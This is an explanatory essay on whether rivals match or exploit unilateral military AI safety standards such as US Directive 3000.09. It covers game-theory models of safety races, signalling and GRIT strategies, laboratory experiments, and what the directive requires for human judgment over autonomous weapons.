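# Unilateral military AI safety standards: do rivals match them or exploit them?

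## What is a unilateral military AI safety standard, and what race is it meant to slow?

A unilateral military AI safety standard is a rule that a state adopts for its own forces' use of artificial intelligence without requiring any other state to adopt it first. Such a rule may set how much testing a weapon needs, who must approve it, or how much control a person must keep over it. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons that the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It covers only American forces. A second example, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, began as an American initiative in 2023, and dozens of other states have since endorsed it.

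States have reasons of their own for such rules, such as preventing drones from attacking friendly forces. Supporters also hope that if one major military keeps up its tests, others may feel less need to skip theirs. The opposite fear is that the careful state will lose time and a less careful rival will take advantage of the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, American officials have said that competitors could compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons by developing them first.

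### The safety margin

Competition threatens to wear down the safety margin, which is the testing, review, human oversight and technical limits that a military keeps beyond what it needs to make a weapon function. For example, a drone that carries an explosive charge and recognises tanks with a camera functions if it can find and hit a tank on a clear test range. The safety margin could include another six months of testing before troops receive the drone, during which the military jams its radio, feeds it false position signals, and parks inflatable decoys and farm tractors beside the real tanks. The margin could also include programming the drone to break off if it leaves an assigned area or exceeds a time limit.

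The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's "failure", along with coding errors and human mistakes. The department wants to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not to zero, while the weapon still does its job, which leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgment.

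Before the current AI boom, schedule pressure cut safety testing on the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case is therefore decent evidence that militaries cut tests when time is short, but it doesn't show that they do so because of rivals.

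### The race-to-the-bottom argument

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each side lowers its safety margin because it expects the others to lower theirs. The argument that military AI invites one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety costs time or capability.
2. Lost time is dangerous, because a rival that fields first may gain an advantage.
3. No state can be sure how careful its rivals are.
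4. So each side cuts its margin, and each cut gives the others a further reason to expect haste.

The first premise is only partly true. A drone that mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one is ineffective as well as unsafe, and Scharre points out that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment. Some of the safety margin therefore also makes the weapon better. The argument applies to the rest, such as trials for rare failures or a human veto that slows the weapon down. Competition can weaken these safeguards in two ways. A rush to field new systems cuts into testing, while a faster pace of battle reduces human oversight, because a person who has to approve each shot may be too slow against a machine that needs no approval. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if rivals' machines made faster decisions, even bad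 ones.

The Pentagon has taken an official position on the second premise. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) declared that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the policies that inhibit rapid fielding. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this logic, arguing that AI development without restraints leaves a country more vulnerable. That argument concerns AI development in general. For a single weapon, the danger of delay surely depends on how long the delay lasts and whether there is a war under way.

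The safety argument holds even without an actual arms race, as long as officials believe they are racing. Talk of a race can create that belief, and *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that the arms-race narrative introduces risks of its own. Scharre thinks there wasn't an arms race. He cites an estimate that the US spent $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. The classic definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth in total military spending, above 10 per cent a year. His spending estimate is old, however, and the Pentagon's 2026 memorandum itself uses the phrase "AI arms race".

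The third premise is that states are uncertain about their rivals, but official language is often more confident. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example. Despite this pessimism about rivals, the memorandum orders rigorous testing of American systems. Still, a government that is sure its rivals are rushing has more reason to hurry than one that is unsure.

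How far each side cuts safety should vary. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on technology races between states, describes actors who rush to deploy because a competitor may otherwise reap the benefits. It says the rush could be milder or worse depending on how sharply safety trades off against performance and on who is ahead. Inside a country, a regulator can stop such a spiral. Scharre draws the comparison with stock markets, where automated trading contributed to sudden crashes and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading for everyone at once. No regulator has that power over armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point about a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

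### Two games

Two game theory models of the problem lead to different conclusions about whether one state's care can help. In both, two states choose at the same time between being careful (keeping the margin) and being hasty (cutting it). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state in the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival. Higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a hasty state that faces a careful rival gets the best result of all:

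| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
| State careful | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| State hasty | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side scores higher by being hasty, getting 5 instead of 4 if its rival is careful and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is hasty. Each side therefore chooses haste, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 if both had been careful.

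The assurance game changes one payoff. Haste against a careful rival now brings 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the lead is small or because untested weapons do their owner too much harm:

| Assurance game | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
| State careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State hasty | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each state does best by matching its rival's choice, so mutual care and mutual haste are both stable. Which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, care averages 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* points and haste averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Care is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. A state that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to be careful will choose haste (2.4 against 2.2), while at 60 per cent it will choose care (2.8 against 2.6). In the prisoner's dilemma, care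 averages 1 + 3*p* and haste 2 + 3*p*, so haste is better by one point at every value of *p*.

The numbers are illustrative, and changing them would move the one-half threshold. The third premise of the numbered argument, uncertainty about rivals, matters only in the assurance game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state would cut corners on safety even if it were certain that its rival was careful. Much of the disagreement about unilateral standards is over how much a state gains by hurrying while its rival takes care, the payoff set at 3 in the assurance game and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

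### Treaties, deals, declarations and unilateral rules

Governments have several ways to try to get both themselves and their rivals to be careful. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. In a bilateral deal, two rivals each give something up because the other does. In a politically binding declaration, a group of states announces that it will follow certain practices, and a state that breaks its word loses credibility but violates no law. All of these try to get several states to act together, whereas a unilateral standard commits only the state that adopts it. That state doesn't have to negotiate, but its rival promises nothing in return and remains free to choose whether to be careful.

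The Political Declaration is only partly unilateral. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe it as a set of guidelines that the United States developed and that other states may endorse, with no new obligations under international law. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop it. He and Jenks trace its clause on bias to one of the Pentagon's own AI principles, and they illustrate the oversight it calls for with the reviews by senior officials that Directive 3000.09 already required. The declaration therefore began largely as one state's own rules, which it then offered to others. Governments that endorse the declaration share a political commitment, whereas the United States adopted the directive without waiting for any of them.

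### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and pays no attention to how clever the software is.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

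An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's automated defence against incoming missiles is an example if a crew member can call off the engagement. The missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The American Switchblade 600 is a drone that crashes into its target. In early versions, a human pilot chose the target and did most of the flying, and onboard guidance took over for the final dive.

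The categories differ in subtle ways. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The tank-hunting drone described earlier would be semi-autonomous if an operator sent it after that column, and autonomous if it searched for any tank of the right type. Policy can also move a weapon from one category to another without any change to the hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as operator-supervised. Anduril said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still made the final decision on each target, which made the drone semi-autonomous in use.

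US policy bans none of the three. It requires every such weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a flexible phrase that does not mean a person must approve each engagement.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

- November 2012: The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09, one of the first initiatives of its kind, as Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, notes.
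- 2014: The United States joins informal UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons.
- 2017: The talks become a formal Group of Governmental Experts, by the Congressional Research Service's dating.
- February 2020: The Pentagon adopts five ethical principles for AI.
- 25 January 2023: The revised directive takes effect; Kahn finds more clarification in it than change.
- 16 February 2023: The Political Declaration makes its first appearance, at a summit in The Hague.
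- 1 November 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris announces 32 endorsing states.
- 22 November 2023: The count stands at 47, as Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reports.
- 19–20 March 2024: Endorsing states, now 54, hold their first plenary, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's notice.
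- 27 November 2024: The number of endorsers reaches 58.
- Fiscal years 2024 to 2026: Congress uses three annual defence acts to require reports on changes to the directive, on approvals and deployments of autonomous weapons, and on waivers.
- 9 January 2026: The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum makes speed the priority.
- February 2026: The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clash over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters.
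- 5 June 2026: The White House orders an update of the directive within 90 days, and a review every year.
- 3 September 2026: The 90 days run out; by early December no reliable public report of a new text has appeared.
- 30 September 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots.
- 30 November 2026: A memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports.

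### Matched, ignored or exploited

If the first state announces its six months of decoy trials and carries them out, a rival can respond to this unilateral standard in three ways.

A rival matches the standard, or reciprocates, if it adopts or keeps comparable restraint because the first state did. A rival that runs decoy trials only because its own generals distrust the drone has not matched the standard, even if the two states' rules are similar.

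The rival ignores the standard if it behaves as it would have without it and gains no military advantage from the other side's restraint. Such a rival may be careless, or it may be quite careful for its own reasons.

The rival has exploited the standard if it does not match the restraint and gains a military advantage from it, for instance by fielding its drones during those six months against forces that have no equivalent. The advantage has to come from the first state's restraint, so faster fielding alone does not prove exploitation. The rival may have moved faster because it had a bigger budget or was at war. The two tables do not distinguish between a rival that exploits the standard and one that merely ignores it, because they give the careful state 1 against any hasty opponent, as though haste always gave a military advantage.

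## How could restraining yourself change what a rival does?

If a state adds six months of decoy trials to its own drone programme, its rival will change course in response only if the trials alter what it expects, what it wants or what others will let it do. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself (Schelling, 1980).

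Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, and a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The trick fails if the seller can't see the bet, or if the third person will cancel it for a small fee.

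Such a bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes an actor for later abandoning a stated course or makes it difficult to do so. A law that forbids the army to field a drone before its decoy trials would be another. In the prisoner's dilemma table, haste always brings a state one point more than care, so the penalty for breaking the law must be more than one point, or the state will do better by breaking it.

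The house seller gives in to a final offer because accepting it is his best reply. But a rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs does best by hurrying, even if the law works perfectly and the rival knows it. The law guarantees that the first state will be careful, so the rival can count on getting 5 if it hurries, compared with 4 if it is careful too.

Schelling compares two games. In the first, only the player who makes the promise could gain by cheating, while the other merely fears being cheated, so an unconditional promise is enough to bring both to a better outcome. In the second, a prisoner's dilemma, both could gain by cheating, and if they move in turn, the promise has to depend on what the other player does. A unilateral standard starts out unconditional, but it could still change a rival's behaviour in at least five ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

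### Reassuring a fearful rival

Some rivals hurry only because they expect the other side to hurry. Schelling imagines a country that everyone knows is close to acquiring an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon. The country may have good reason to renounce the weapon, if it can do so believably, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike before the weapon is ready.

Reassurance works only if the rival has assurance-game payoffs, meaning it prefers to be careful if the other side is, and sees the first state's choice before making its own. Suppose the first state does choose first and openly, and let *p* be the probability that its rival has assurance-game payoffs rather than prisoner's-dilemma ones.

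If the first state is careful, an assurance-game rival will be careful too and the state gets a payoff of 4, but a prisoner's-dilemma rival will hurry and leave it with 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival is the assurance-game type, the state's average payoff from being careful is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If the first state hurries, either kind of rival will hurry too, and the state gets 2. Care is therefore better on average when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 1/3.

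When the two states chose at the same time, care was the better choice only if the rival was more likely than not to be careful too. Moving first helps because a state's care can now lead the rival to be careful, whereas before the state could only guess what the rival would do. A government that puts *p* at 40 per cent can expect a payoff of 2.2 from care and 2 from haste.

The threshold also depends on how much the state suffers if it has misjudged its rival. The harm might be small because the decoy trials can run while the factory is still being built. If a careful state facing a hasty rival therefore gets 1.8 instead of 1, care is better when 4*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, and the threshold falls to 1/11. Even a government that sees only a 10 per cent chance of a responsive rival should then choose care, though the margin is small (2.02 against 2).

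A standard that requires little sacrifice is safe to adopt, but it reveals little about a state's intentions. A hostile state, meaning one that would exploit a careful rival if it could, would adopt it too, planning to drop the trials it requires once the rival had slowed down. The rival knows this and trusts the standard less. If the first state couldn't drop the trials, the rival could rely on them whatever the motive behind them, but governments can drop most military rules fairly easily. To reassure a rival, a state has to make its standard hard to abandon or make a sacrifice for it that a hostile state would not make.

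### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called these remedies tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by ensuring that domestic audiences will punish them if they don't follow through. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Either can be a costly signal, an action that gives evidence of an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would not accept its consequences.

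A president who tells voters that no drone will enter service without decoy trials has tied her hands somewhat, because her opponents can hold a broken promise against her. A defence ministry that builds a test range and holds back its drones for six months has sunk costs. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon's analysis separated them, and the two are still easy to confuse when the subject is safety standards. The ministry's spending on the test range is evidence of what it wanted at the time, but doesn't stop it from skipping next year's trials.

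Tying its hands restrains a government later only if somebody notices a breach and cares about it. Schelling points out that a government can pledge its reputation only in public, and that the pledge fails if nobody can observe the outcome, which is a problem for tests that armies run in secret. He also thinks that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle, because a number picked from a continuous scale is hard to defend, and that confusion about what counts as compliance weakens a commitment. "No decoy trials, no deployment" should therefore tie a government's hands better than a promise of adequate testing. A democracy may be able to let public opinion bind it in a way that a totalitarian government cannot. If so, an authoritarian rival would struggle to make a similar commitment, even if it were sincere.

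A low-cost standard may still be able to signal a state's intentions. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. One is the reducible cost, which the sender incurs at the start but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A test range fits this description quite well because it is useful to a state that intends to keep testing, but a waste of money for one that intends to stop.

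### How big should the first step be?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled reassurance between states that don't know each other's intentions. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a two-round version of the model and tested it in a laboratory. Each player is either benign, with assurance-game preferences, or hostile, with prisoner's-dilemma preferences, and doesn't know which the other is. "Trust" is the probability that the other player is benign. In the second round, a benign player gets $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperator, 33 cents if both defect and nothing if the other player exploits it. A hostile player gets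 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploitation. The first round has the same structure, but the experimenters varied its stakes from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double.

A little arithmetic with these payoffs shows why the size of the first step matters. Say that trust is one in three, and that players treat cooperation in the first round as proof of benign intentions:

| First-round stakes, relative to second | Benign player: cooperate / defect at first | Hostile player: cooperate / defect at first |
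|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $0.62 / $0.42 | $0.60 / $0.44 |
| Equal | $0.89 / $0.78 | $0.78 / $0.89 |
| Double | $1.22 / $1.22 | $1.00 / $1.44 |

The figures are expected earnings over both rounds. When the first round's stakes are small, a hostile player earns more by pretending to be benign, so cooperating doesn't show that a player is benign. When the two rounds have equal stakes, the benign player earns more by cooperating and the hostile one by defecting, so cooperating does show it. When the first round's stakes are double the second's, the risk is so large that even the benign player gains nothing by cooperating. For military AI, banning weapons that nobody plans to build would be too small a step, and grounding every autonomous weapon would be too large. A testing rule that delays one useful class of drone might be about right.

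Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other, but this depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploiter gets 5 and mutual care is worth 4, as in the earlier tables, then by the same calculation there is no workable first step once trust falls below one in six, because a hostile state then has so much to gain by convincingly pretending to be benign.

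Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, and ran 18 sessions in which random pairs played the game between 24 and 43 times. The players behaved roughly as Kydd's logic predicts, but the effects were weaker. Benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperative signals were better evidence of a benign player when the stakes were higher. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate after a first round with intermediate stakes. Even then, they did so only a little over 40 per cent of the time across all levels of trust, and at best 54 per cent when trust was high. When trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

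Undue pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. When a rational benign player would have cooperated at the start, real benign players defected 43 per cent of the time. Those who defected guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. In one high-trust condition, defectors earned an average of 65 cents, when cooperating at first would have earned them 91.

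The one-third threshold holds only if every assurance-game rival responds to care with care. If such a rival responds that way half the time, *p* must be above 2/3 for the first state to go ahead. With the standard that does little harm if the rival doesn't match it, the threshold rises only from 1/11 to 2/11. The case for this kind of restraint is therefore stronger when rivals read signals less reliably.

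### Restraint that depends on the rival's response

Even a rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs may match a standard if the first state's future compliance depends on the rival's. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and the first will continue its decoy trials only as long as the rival does. A rival that stops gets 5 instead of 4 for one year, then 2 instead of 4 in every later year. The rival does better to continue its trials if it values each year's payoff more than a third as much as the previous year's.

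The rival must therefore care enough about the future, and a government fighting for survival may not. The first state must also notice cheating reasonably soon. If the rival values each year half as much as the one before, it will keep up its trials if the first state would notice a breach after one year, but abandon them if it would take two. Armies may not be able to observe each other's tests that well.

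It is also hard for a state to punish a rival by dropping its own safety measures. A state that skips decoy trials because its rival did puts its own soldiers at risk, and where the trials make the drone more effective, stopping them would be foolish. The threat is believable only for safety measures that put the state at some military disadvantage. For the rest, it would have to retaliate in another way, such as by fielding more drones.

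The psychologist Charles Osgood built a Cold War strategy around conditional restraint and called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. The Harvard Crimson (1961), in a report on his ideas, gave a working definition of a unilateral initiative as peaceful activity that "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". One example was the withdrawal of some foreign bases. Applied to the decoy trials, the strategy would go like this:

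1. The state declares that it wants to reduce tension and names an interest it shares with the rival, such as avoiding an accidental clash between drones.
2. It announces a particular step and a date, say decoy trials for one new drone from March, and invites the rival to do something comparable.
3. It carries out the step on time, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and lets the rival see as much of it as security allows.
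4. Throughout, it keeps its capacity to retaliate.
5. If the rival responds in kind, the state takes a somewhat bolder step, perhaps of a different sort.
6. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion, and then offers a new conciliatory step.

In Osgood's GRIT strategy, as a Macmillan psychology textbook describes it, one side announces shared interests and its intent, then makes small conciliatory acts while keeping the power to retaliate. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. GCSP (2025), a security-policy centre in Geneva, warns that an adversary may see a poorly signalled unilateral step as weakness and exploit it, and advises governments to include an invitation to reciprocate.

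Some more recent advice conflicts with Osgood's. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines three American and Soviet initiatives on nuclear and biological weapons. To make reciprocation more likely, it recommends steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, taken when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation. It also suggests discussing a step privately with the rival first, so that it doesn't look like a propaganda stunt. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases can support only tentative conclusions. Kydd's model suggests a way to combine the two approaches, by starting with a small step that still requires some sacrifice and raising the stakes as trust grows.

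### Mistakes and forgiveness

A simpler conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which 14 strategies played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another. However, it handles mistakes badly.

Suppose two states both follow tit-for-tat, and one choice in a hundred goes wrong, perhaps because a commander fields a drone without the required trials. The other state retaliates, the first answers the retaliation, and they keep retaliating in turn until another mistake ends the cycle or makes it worse. In the long run each state is careful only half the time, and with the earlier payoffs it averages 3 points a round instead of 4. If both states forgive one lapse in ten at random, they are careful more than 90 per cent of the time.

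In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis to compare several ways of handling errors. They found that a generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, is highly effective against players who have not adapted to errors. Against players who have adapted, a contrite version restores cooperation even more quickly. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without striking back.

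For military AI, generosity would mean not treating every stray drone as proof that the rival has changed its policy. Contrition would mean admitting that one's own drone strayed because of a skipped test, and not retaliating when the rival responds. Both are harder for governments than for computer programs, because domestic critics can accuse a government of weakness. But strict reciprocity seems especially risky, because an accidental software failure and a deliberate cut in testing can look the same from abroad.

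### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT by having people play the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a preset strategy. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds each. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Participants cooperated more with it than with opponents that played tit-for-tat silently, competed and used announcements to deceive, or cooperated half the time. The advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents were cooperating steadily without announcements. Groups responded to GRIT as well as individuals did, which is mildly encouraging because committees make most decisions about weapons.

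A rival can wait to see a unilateral standard before it chooses how to respond, so it knows exactly what it could exploit. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested this arrangement with 96 people, who chose before, after or at the same time as a simulated opponent. Even when they chose second, people cooperated more with an opponent that used GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction) than with one that cooperated half the time. The difference lasted through ten final rounds in which the opponent always cooperated and no longer punished anybody.

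Another experiment tested a situation close to Schelling's puzzle. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. For the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. For the next ten, the opponent used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT, not to tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

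GRIT can also invite exploitation, though. For *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) told 80 people they were in an arms race and gave them six options. They cooperated more with GRIT than with tit-for-tat, and most of all when the GRIT opponent communicated with them. But they also took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat opponent. Communication made them less likely to deceive their opponent. Betz varied strategy and communication separately, which makes the comparison fairer than one between an opponent that explains itself and one that stays silent.

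The percentages should not be applied to governments. The students played 30 rounds in one sitting for small stakes and learned after each round exactly what their opponent did, whereas a drone programme takes years, its failures may kill people, and outsiders can't see most of its tests. The student results could overstate or understate how well signals work between governments. Yoder and Haynes think policymakers may be more rational than the students, which would make signals work better than in the laboratory, but they are not confident of this.

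The direction of the results is more credible than their size. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory research and studies of relations between nations. Both showed that general reciprocity, combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition, usually elicits cooperation.

The experimenters could also guarantee that both sides would gain from mutual restraint, which no government can do. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 2011) examines American-Soviet talks that had come close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955. Declassified documents indicate that the United States didn't want an agreement at the time, so the two sides were not in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that would rather race than have both sides hold back has no reason to reciprocate restraint.

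### A text that others can copy

A state that publishes its safety standard saves others from having to write one, which can help even a rival. A government that wants to match its rival's care may not know whether four months of trials are as good as six, or whether a test against inflatable tanks is enough without jamming. A clear standard lets both sides judge by the same criteria. In an assurance game, where each side prefers to be careful if the other is, that may help both choose care.

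Publishing a standard for a rival to copy works only if the rival already wants a rule, or at least doesn't mind having one. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains by rushing ahead whatever the other side does. Copying the text doesn't change that, so it gives the rival no more reason to keep the rule, though the rival may gladly adopt the wording for show. The text must also be specific. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to be clear about the scope and limits of an initiative and to demonstrate publicly that they have carried it out.

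Copying restraint has some precedent in space. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson argues that national pledges not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests can become a lasting shared practice, especially if UN resolutions and regular reporting reinforce them. Another contributor, Rabia Akhtar, makes the more modest argument that unilateral steps by India and Pakistan can buy time and make behaviour more predictable even if no agreement follows. A rival that knows a drone will turn back at the edge of its assigned area can plan around that, whether or not it programs its own drones the same way.

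### Pressure through allies and suppliers

If reassurance and example don't change a rival's behavior, someone it depends on might. Suppose one company makes the camera software for drones in a dozen countries, and its biggest customer starts to demand records of decoy trials. The company may find it cheaper to test every version than to maintain a separate, less tested one. Its other customers then get some of the added safety without asking for it. An ally that wants to operate alongside the first state's forces may also have to meet the same tests.

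Pressure of this kind could work on a rival with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs because it changes those payoffs. If a supplier withholds parts from untested drones, and this lowers the rival's payoff from rushing by more than one point, rushing is no longer worthwhile. A supplier with many customers may also be harder to persuade than a government. Schelling notes that a negotiator involved in many similar negotiations can convincingly refuse a concession by saying that everyone else would ask for it too.

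Pressure from a supplier or ally works only if the rival depends on it and cannot replace it at a tolerable price. The supplier also needs a reason to insist on the standards, such as a large, safety-conscious customer that would otherwise leave. These conditions are plausible for a medium-sized country that imports its drones, but much less so for a great power with its own factories, which would have good reason to respond to the pressure by building more of them. This pressure is therefore likely to be weakest against the rivals that most worry the state that restrains itself.

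### Showing that safety serves the adopter

A rival may be hurrying because it overestimates the benefit of haste. Suppose it believes that hurrying while the first state takes care is worth 5. The first state then reports that its decoy trials caught a serious fault, in which its drones began to turn back towards friendly vehicles after a minute of jamming. The rival's engineers suspect that their own drones have the same fault, and their government lowers its estimate to 3. The rival is now an assurance-game player, meaning that it prefers to take care if the first state does.

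Here the first state does not need to prove good intentions. Bidgood and Revill note that even steps a state takes entirely out of self-interest can improve relations. But the rival has to believe the report, have weapons similar enough for the lesson to apply, and care about preventing the same failures. A government that accepts heavy losses among its own troops may learn about the fault and field the drone anyway.

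Another objection is that a detailed report of what fooled the drone would show enemies how to fool it. The state could announce that the trials had prevented a disaster and keep the details secret, but a suspicious rival would then have little reason to believe the claim.

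## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Directive 3000.09 sets rules for how the Pentagon designs, tests and uses weapons with autonomous functions, and requires top officials to approve some of them. It doesn't ban any weapon. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, but the latest public text appears to be the one that took effect in January 2023.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre, the analyst who doubts that there is an AI arms race, led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his commentary on the revised text.

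The directive's main aim is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The Department of Defense defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows. For example, a drone might mistake a farm tractor for a tank, or hit the right tank but kill far more bystanders than its commander accepted.

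Neither version of the directive lists influence on other countries among its purposes. Officials were presenting it as an example by January 2023, and may have done so earlier. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023) reports that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the revision, said it would help the United States remain the global leader in safety as well as in new systems. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) also describes the department as a global leader in responsible development and cites the 2012 directive as evidence. The directive therefore looks like an internal safety rule that officials later presented as a model.

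Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, took on the job of updating the directive in 2022. He called the result "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That is fair overall, but some of the new wording makes a practical difference.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Developers must design every covered weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person has to judge the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon may then act on its own. If an officer studies the terrain, checks for civilians, chooses a search area and launches the tank-hunting drone, that could satisfy the requirement even if nobody sees the tank before the drone hits it.

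The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 American white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. In 2016, American diplomats had described the wording as deliberately vague, according to Just Security. The vagueness lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a village, but two careful officials could disagree about how it applies to the same drone.

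The requirements for the operator's controls are easier to check. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that they should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training.

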